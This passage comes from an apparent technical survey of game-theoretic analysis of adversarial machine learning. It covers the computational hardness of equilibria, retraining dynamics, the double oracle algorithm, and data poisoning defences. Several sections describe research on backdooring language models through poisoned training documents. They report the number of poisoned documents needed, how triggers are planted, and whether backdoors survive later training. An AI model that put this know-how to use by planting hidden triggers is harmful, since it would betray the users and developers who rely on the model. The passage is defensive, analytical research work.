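The formula for the worst attack also exists only for simple models. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that earlier equilibrium analyses of adversarial training cover only toy models. It suggests a similar mechanism for robust overfitting in neural networks, where accuracy under attack falls on new data late in training but keeps rising on the training set. The paper attributes this overfitting to networks memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops.

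### Grids, and the class PPAD

Instead of relying on retraining, a learner could compute an equilibrium directly. It could follow the finite-grid proof of Glicksberg's theorem and solve the game on a grid. If the game is zero-sum, linear programming can do this in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But with ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 strategies and twenty give 10²⁰, so the table soon becomes too large to write down.

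Complexity theory can indicate whether a much faster method is likely to exist. The usual notion of a hard problem, NP-completeness, concerns questions such as whether a solution exists. Brouwer's theorem already guarantees that a fixed point exists, so the difficulty lies in finding one. Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems of this kind.

The standard PPAD problem, End-of-the-Line, has 2ᴺ points connected by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out. We are given a point with an arrow out but none in, and two small programs that compute the next and previous point on any line. The line from this starting point can't go on forever or return to itself, so another endpoint must exist, and the problem is to find one. We could follow the arrows from the start, but with N = 100 the line may have around 10³⁰ points.

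Computing a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game that is not zero-sum is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to the class PPAD and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD, and nobody has found one.

This is a worst-case result, so although no known algorithm is fast on every game, many games may still be easy. It also depends on the unproved assumption that PPAD problems are hard. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis (1989) proved a lower bound without this assumption, for algorithms that can only evaluate a continuous map at points they choose. For some continuous maps, the number of evaluations such an algorithm needs to find an approximate fixed point grows exponentially with the dimension.

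### Zero-sum games without convexity

In a zero-sum game with payoff f(x, y), the learner chooses x to minimise f and the attacker chooses y to maximise it. The game is convex-concave if f is convex in x and concave in y. Algorithms can solve convex-concave games in time polynomial in the dimension and the number of digits of accuracy. Simple procedures can still fail on these games, so a procedure's failure does not prove that a problem is hard. For example, if f = xy and both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) by √(1 + η²), and they spiral outwards.

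Games involving neural networks are generally neither convex nor concave. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) shows that even deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard. Researchers therefore look for approximate stationary points, where neither player can improve at more than a small rate by moving slightly. This requirement is very weak. For example, if the damage is (x − y)² and both players choose ½, both slopes are zero, so the point is stationary, but the attacker could raise the damage from 0 to ¼ by moving to 0 or 1.

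If only one side of the problem lacks convexity, finding an approximate stationary point takes a number of steps polynomial in the dimension and in 1/δ, where δ is the permitted error. If both sides lack convexity, even an approximate stationary point is hard to find. The 2020 paper proved PPAD-completeness for games with joint constraints, where each player's allowed choices depend on the other's choice. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proved PPAD-hardness even when payoffs are linear in each player's choice, if the two players have different constraints of this kind.

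An attacker's budget usually doesn't depend on the learner's parameters, so these results left out the most natural case. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, settled it by proving PPAD-hardness when each player independently chooses numbers between 0 and 1. Several papers extended this result within months:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, removed the assumption about PPAD for algorithms that can only evaluate the payoff and its slopes. In the worst case, such algorithms need exponentially many evaluations, even if they can do unlimited computation in between.
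- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard for quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
- *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) covers games in which each player chooses a single number. Deterministic algorithms need a number of evaluations at least proportional to 1/√δ in the worst case, so two more digits of accuracy take ten times as many.

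Games between teams are also hard to solve, even with finitely many options. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two players with a shared payoff face two opponents and teammates randomise independently. This could describe two spammers with the same aim against two separately run filters. If teammates could randomise jointly, each team would act as a single player, and linear programming would solve the game. Modelling all attackers as a single opponent therefore makes the computation easier, but assumes that they coordinate.

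These hardness results are all worst-case. Bernasconi and Castiglioni, for example, build a payoff that simulates a circuit of logic gates, so that finding a stationary point means solving a problem about the circuit. A spam filter's loss may have no such structure. Extra structure can also make a neural game tractable, as in the very wide networks discussed earlier, where hidden convexity lets gradient steps reach an equilibrium.

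### Retraining just beyond the threshold

Perdomo and colleagues left open how hard it is to find a stable model when ρ is above 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that the problem is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1. For an error of 0.001, it is hard even when ρ is at most about 1.07, the loss is squared loss and the data change linearly with the model.

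Suppose T is a map whose fixed points are hard to find, and the data react so that retraining moves the model from x to (1 − λ)x + λT(x), where λ is small. This new map has the same fixed points as T. If T multiplies distances by at most K, the new map multiplies them by at most 1 − λ + λK, which is close to 1. But the search must be more precise, because each step is only λ times as long as under T.

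The one-dimensional example has the same kind of loss and reaction, and ρ = 2, but its fixed point is easy to find. If the retrained value is above the current one, the fixed point lies higher, and otherwise it lies lower, so the learner can keep halving the interval and after 20 deployments knows the fixed point to within 0.000004. This method does not work with many parameters. The limits on the parameters are also essential to the difficulty, because without them a linear reaction would give a system of linear equations, which is easy to solve if the learner knows the reaction.

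Anagnostides and colleagues also give an algorithm for ρ slightly above 1. If ρ is at most 1 + δ, the algorithm finds a stable model with an error of order δ^(1/4), in time polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of digits in δ. A learner could instead add a penalty that lowers ρ below 1, but this changes the fixed point. In the example with a = 2, adding 0.75θ² to the loss makes retraining converge, but to 0.222 instead of 1/3.

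Randomising gets around the hardness. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that if a learner deploys T models in turn, drawing one of them at random gives a stable mixture, up to an error of the learner's regret divided by T. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data. For many standard algorithms with convex losses, the error goes to zero as T grows. The theorem holds for any reaction, even a discontinuous one.

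The cycle between −2 and 2 does not have low regret. The data have mean 5 after the learner deploys −2 and mean −3 after it deploys 2, so the average squared error is 37, ignoring the spread of the data. Deploying 1 every time would have given an error of 16 on the same data.

In the example without a stable model, a learner who publishes 0.49 or 0.5 with equal probability sees outcomes of 1 and 0 equally often. Its average squared error is 0.255, and the best fixed value on these data, 0.5, would have an error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore almost stable. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because stability only compares the whole mixture with a single fixed model. The data react to the model drawn, so a learner who drew 0.49 would still rather switch to 1 once the outcomes arrive.

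### The double oracle algorithm

In a zero-sum game with compact strategy sets and a continuous payoff, a mixed strategy can involve infinitely many probabilities. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) avoids a full grid by adding strategies only when they prove useful:

1. Choose a few strategies for each player.
2. Find a mixed equilibrium of the finite game restricted to these strategies, by linear programming.
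3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's mixture among all the strategies of the original game.
4. Calculate what these responses achieve. The attacker's best response gives the most that the defender's mixture can lose, and the defender's best response gives the least that the attacker's mixture can gain. The value of the game lies between these bounds.
5. If the bounds differ by no more than a chosen tolerance δ, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the players' lists and return to step 2.

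In the game with damage |x − y|, let both players start with the single option 0:

| Round | Attacker's options | Defender's options | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Bounds on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Both choose 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | Attacker chooses 1, defender 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Both mix 0 and 1 equally | ½ to ½ |

The algorithm stops after three rounds with an exact equilibrium. The defender's mixture differs from the earlier solution, in which the defender always chooses ½, but guarantees the same average damage.

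If the original game is finite, the algorithm reaches an exact equilibrium after finitely many rounds, even with δ = 0. If the game is infinite and δ is positive, the algorithm finds a δ-equilibrium after finitely many rounds, and each player mixes finitely many strategies. The theorem gives no bound on the number of rounds. It also requires a continuous payoff, so it does not cover the game against data filters. For that game, Ou and Samavi instead search for a fixed number of radii.

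Step 3 is the main obstacle in machine learning, because the algorithm needs exact best responses. The attacker's best response is the most damaging data set against a mixture of models, and finding it can be as hard as the problems above. A search that stops at a local maximum may underestimate the damage. The bounds can then appear to meet even though a much better attack exists, which makes the defender's guarantee false. If each search is guaranteed to come within η of the best response, the result is still a (δ + 2η)-equilibrium, but a heuristic attack on a neural network has no such guarantee.

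*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the method beyond two-player zero-sum games. Step 2 also becomes harder in these games, because linear programming no longer applies in general and finding an equilibrium of the restricted game is PPAD-complete in the worst case. Both steps may therefore be intractable for a contractor who wants to block one email without ruining the whole filter, even though Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

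## What existence results say about real poisoning and real defences

A computer stores data and model weights with finitely many digits. If an attacker can add at most 250 documents of at most 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), there are finitely many possible attacks and models. By Nash's theorem, the game has a mixed equilibrium, however irregular its payoffs are. But there are far too many attacks to list. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their number has more than two million digits.

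There is therefore rarely any doubt that an equilibrium exists once the attacker has a limited budget. If another assumption fails, there is usually still a game with an equilibrium, but it may be the wrong game for predicting damage or choosing a defence.

### A limited but unknown budget

If the attacker has no limit, an equilibrium may not exist, because one more poisoned point may always do more damage. Real attackers have limits, but the defender usually has to guess them. A wrong guess doesn't affect whether an equilibrium exists, but it can make the equilibrium strategy a poor defence.

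In the solved filter game, the best mixture of filters holds the average loss to 0.632. Suppose the attacker controls three times as many points as the defender assumed, so the damage from poisoning triples. The same mixture then has an average loss of 1.368, with 3/e ≈ 1.104 from poisoning and 0.264 from losing genuine data. This is worse than discarding all the data, which would give a loss of 1. A defender who knew how many points the attacker controlled could have held the loss to 0.950.

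Researchers often state the attacker's budget as a share of the training data. This can be misleading for backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to try to make the models write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise.

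With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

A defender might assume that an attacker controls at most 0.001% of the tokens. For the smaller model, this is about 71 documents of average length, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the larger model, it is about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needed. Souly and colleagues therefore recommend counting poisoned examples instead of stating a percentage. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a finished model trains further on a smaller data set. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack.

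They tested only a few simple behaviours, and did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since found that backdoors from poisoning at most 0.1% of the initial training data can survive this later training, and that attack success rose with model size up to 4 billion parameters.

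The share of poisoned data still matters if the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with a poisoned share ε and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was roughly Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and the length of training. A realistic game may therefore need one limit on the number of poisoned documents and another on their share. An equilibrium exists with either limit, so a modeller can't use the existence theorem to choose between them.

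### Payoffs that the defender cannot measure

A finite game has an equilibrium whether or not the players know the payoffs, but they need to know the payoffs to find it. In the game with crude and discreet points, suppose unfiltered crude points really reduce the defender's accuracy by 20 points instead of 12. A defender who still filters two thirds of the time then loses 8 points on average against crude points. Always filtering would have limited the loss to 6 points, and the correct mixture, which filters 80% of the time, would have limited it to 5.6.

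A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't measure how often the attack works. Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can fail to detect backdoors. The attacker may also lack information, and Ma and colleagues design some of their attacks on rankings for this case.

A model can include this uncertainty by giving each player a probability distribution over the other's possible payoffs. An equilibrium still exists if there are finitely many possibilities. However, the standard version of this model assumes that both players start from the same probabilities, which is hard to justify for a mail provider and an unknown spammer.

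### Models that jump when the data change

Glicksberg's theorem requires continuous payoffs, but it does not require the trained model to change continuously with its data. The model's continuity matters when the attacker moves first, because a jump in the model can leave the attacker without a best data set.

Halder and colleagues give conditions under which small amounts of poison have smooth effects. The main ones are that the loss functions equal their power series near the clean optimum, and that the clean loss curves upwards there in every direction. A small share ε of poison then moves the optimum roughly in proportion to ε and raises the clean loss roughly in proportion to ε². For example, if the clean loss is θ²/2 and the loss on poisoned data is (θ − 1)²/2, training on the mixture gives θ = ε and a clean loss of ε²/2, so halving the share of poison cuts the clean loss to a quarter.

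Their language models did not follow this rule, because the exponent a was not a whole number. The models could still have changed continuously, since ε^a also goes to zero with ε. But small amounts of poison can do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. In a simplified regression model with rare extreme values, the exponent can be ½, so cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold.

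Jumps in payoff can't remove the equilibrium of a finite game, but they can make a simplified version of the game inaccurate. The finite-grid proof relies on nearby choices having similar payoffs. The attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. A simplified game that offers the attacker only 0 or 100 documents would therefore have an equilibrium in which the defender does nothing and the attack does no harm.

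### A random choice that leaks

A mixed strategy protects the defender only if the attacker doesn't learn the result of the draw. Poisoning gives the defender an advantage here because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker chooses the poisoned samples first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. If the defender draws the filter after collecting the data, the attacker can't learn the result before choosing the samples.

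A randomly drawn filter is harder to keep secret if the learner retrains with it every week, because spammers can see which kinds of message had an effect. The defender then needs to draw a new filter for each retraining. A random defence that protects a finished model is also vulnerable if the attacker can send it many test inputs before the next draw.

In the solved filter game, an attacker who knows the radius always gets 1. If the attacker learns it a tenth of the time, the defender's average loss rises from 0.632 to 0.9 × 0.632 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.669. The simultaneous game still has an equilibrium, but that game no longer describes a contest in which the attacker sometimes knows the radius.

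### Attacks outside the list

When a game allows only certain attacks, its equilibrium gives the defender no guarantee against others. Suppose the attacker in the game with crude and discreet points invents disguised points. Against these, the defender loses 10 points of accuracy without the filter and 9 with it. A defender who still filters two thirds of the time loses 9⅓ on average, instead of the 5⅓ expected at equilibrium.

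The enlarged game also has an equilibrium, and it is pure. The attacker always uses disguised points, the defender always filters, and the defender loses 9. Neither player can gain by deviating, but for the defender this means only that no other option would reduce the loss.

In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so it doesn't matter to the defender which one arises. In other games, some equilibria can be more harmful than others. For example, in the election between Ann and Bob with no penalty for tampering, honest data and successful attacks were both equilibria. We can't tell from an existence proof which will occur.

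### A backdoor game on handwritten digits

In *Strategic safeguarding* (2024), Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues built a game from measured results. The attacker uses a clean-label backdoor, adding a faint pattern to some training images of the digit 3 but leaving their labels correct. The attacker wants the network to mistake other digits with the pattern for 3s. The defender tries to subtract the pattern from incoming images before classifying them.

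In the smallest game, the attacker chooses two strengths for the pattern, one in the training images and one in later inputs, and the defender chooses how strongly to subtract it. Each strength has 14 possible values, which gives 196 attacks and 14 defences. In a second version, the attacker also chooses what share of the 3s to poison. In a third, the defender also chooses what share of inputs to clean.

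Kallas and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for each combination of strategies. The attacker's payoff is the attack success rate, averaged over test images with and without the pattern, as long as the network's accuracy stays above 90%. Otherwise, the defender rejects the network and both players get 0. The game is zero-sum, so linear programming can solve it. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium on the finite grid of strengths, but Glicksberg's theorem would not cover continuous strengths because the payoff jumps at 90% accuracy.

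They found both pure and mixed equilibria. With a wave-like pattern on 5% of the 3s, the attacker always uses the faintest pattern and the defender always subtracts as strongly as possible. With the pattern on half of the 3s, both players randomise. The attacker uses a very faint pattern 91% of the time and stronger ones otherwise. The defender subtracts weakly 72% of the time and at full strength 27% of the time.

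The value of this second game is 0.105. (The tables print the attacker's payoff as negative, but it cannot be negative as defined.) Letting the attacker choose the poisoned share raises the value only to 0.108, compared with 0.106 for the best fixed share. Letting the defender also choose how many inputs to clean lowers the value to 0.064.

The defender seems to do well, since the attack's success rate at equilibrium is only about 9% to 12% when the defender keeps the network. The attack's real effect may be even smaller. About 10% of MNIST images are 3s, so a perfect classifier would label about that share of all images as 3s without any attack. The definition of success excludes genuine 3s, but the reported numbers do not fit it. In one equilibrium, the network classified 96.9% of the images with the pattern correctly, yet the success rate on those images was 10.3%. If every success were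 an error, the two figures could not add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 107.2%. The success rate is also often nearly as high on images without the pattern.

The payoff also counts a rejected network as a complete win for the defender. Kallas and colleagues solved the smallest game for 11 shares of poisoned data and three combinations of patterns. In 11 of these 33 cases, accuracy at equilibrium was below 90% and the value of the game was 0. In the case with 5% of the 3s poisoned, accuracy was 81%, compared with 99% for an ordinary network. The attack was as weak as the game allowed, so the defence must have caused most of the loss in accuracy.

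This is partly because the simulation gives the defender the true pattern mixed with random noise, rather than having the defender estimate the pattern from the data. If half of the 3s carry the pattern at a strength of 0.02, the estimate is 1% pattern and 99% noise. A defender who needs a working classifier gains little from subtracting this estimate. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-sum game doesn't capture cases where a defence harms the system and both sides lose.

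### Poisoning a learner that keeps training

The backdoor game is played once, whereas *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, ICML, 2026) studies a learner that trains on a sequence of T tasks. For each task, the learner minimises its loss on the new data plus a penalty for moving away from its previous model. The defender chooses the penalty. The attacker alters the data of some tasks within a budget and gains whatever the learner loses.

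Attacks fall into classes according to how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each change can be, and whether the changes shift the data in some direction or only add zero-mean noise. Here, a change is bounded if its average squared size grows more slowly than T.

| Poisoned tasks | Size of changes | Type of change | Does the error go to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all tasks | Bounded | Shift | No guarantee |
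| A fixed share of all tasks | Unbounded | Shift or noise | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Yes, with detection |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Bounded | Noise | Yes |

A simple average shows where these boundaries come from. Suppose the true value is 0 in every task and the learner averages all the values it sees. If the attacker shifts a tenth of the tasks by 1, the average approaches 0.1 and stays there as training continues. If the attacker instead adds noise with variance M to every task, the average over T tasks has variance M/T. This goes to zero if M grows more slowly than T, but not if M grows in proportion to T. If the attacker poisons only ten tasks but can shift them by any amount, the learner has to detect and discard them.

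The abstract states that no defence succeeds in the first two cases, but the theorem proves only that, for some learning problems, no method of this type can ensure convergence. Other methods may still work. In the example with a tenth of the tasks shifted by 1, a learner that stored every value could take the median, which stays at 0.

Hu and Duan's learner detects rare attacks by comparing two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of earlier tasks. If the difference is too large, it discards both updates. For linear regression with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan prove that the error is at most of order K²/(εT), where K is the number of poisoned tasks, T is the total number of tasks, and ε is the permitted probability of a false alarm. If the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the learner needs four times as many tasks in total to keep the same bound.

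For frequent noise, the game in each round has an explicit formula for its Nash equilibrium under simplifying assumptions. Suppose, for example, that the model has one parameter, the old estimate has an average squared error of 1, and the new task gives an independent estimate with variance 1. Without an attack, the learner should weight the two equally, which gives an error of ½. If the attacker adds noise with variance 2, the new estimate has variance 3, and the learner does best to give it a weight of only ¼, for an error of ¾. Equal weights would give an error of 1, no better than the old estimate alone. With more parameters, the attacker puts most of the noise in the directions where the model is most sensitive, and the learner adjusts its penalties to protect those directions.

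Hu and Duan split each of the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of them. Their detector identified all the attacks, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of training without an attack. But the experiment can't show which row of the table applies, because ten poisoned tasks out of 100 could be a fixed number or a fixed share, depending on what the attacker does next.

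A method that stores old examples resisted these rare attacks better than ordinary penalised training. Under frequent noise, it did worse.

Most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, but in continual learning an attacker may poison an entire task, as *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) found that four standard defences resist rapid poisoning under some conditions and allow it under others. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, the result depended on how easy the learning problem was.

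### Bounds without an equilibrium

A certified defence comes with a proof that limits the damage any attack within a given budget can do. Hu and Duan's bound for rare attacks is similar in that it limits the error without requiring a prediction of what the attacker will do.

Voting gives a simple certificate for classifiers. The defender divides the training data into groups by a fixed rule that looks at each point separately, trains one model on each group, and lets the models vote. An added point can affect only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 18 that a message is legitimate. Six added points can change at most six votes, which would still leave a majority of 26 to 24, but seven could produce a tie.

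This guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants or knows, even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the defender has no random choice to keep secret. But it depends on the budget, and it can leave each model with little training data. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, even a unanimous vote needs at least 501 models. If they shared the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for a 13-billion-parameter model, each would train on only about 0.5 billion. A defender who can't certify this many documents may still be safe, but has no proof of it.

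In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy keeps its average loss at or below the value of the game against any attack in the model. A strategy that isn't an exact equilibrium can also guarantee a bound on the average loss, as the mixture of two radii in the solved filter game shows. An exact equilibrium also establishes that no defence in the model can guarantee a loss below the value. If the game is not zero-sum, an equilibrium strategy need not protect the defender in this way, because an attacker with other aims may switch to an attack that does more harm.

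### The case for existence results

Existence results can still help a defender decide what kind of defence to look for. In the solved filter game, which has a mixed equilibrium but no pure one, more careful tuning can't make a fixed filter safe against an attacker who learns the radius. The defender should therefore look for a mixture of radii instead of a better single radius.

Sometimes the defender doesn't need to randomise. This is true of learners with a convex loss over a convex set of parameters. It is also true in Hu and Duan's game with frequent noise, where the learner uses a single, non-random penalty in each round. Such a defender doesn't have to train several models or keep a random draw secret.

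These conclusions apply even when an exact equilibrium is too hard to compute, but they do not show whether randomising is worth the effort. In Ou and Samavi's test on Spambase, randomising improved only slightly on the best fixed filter.
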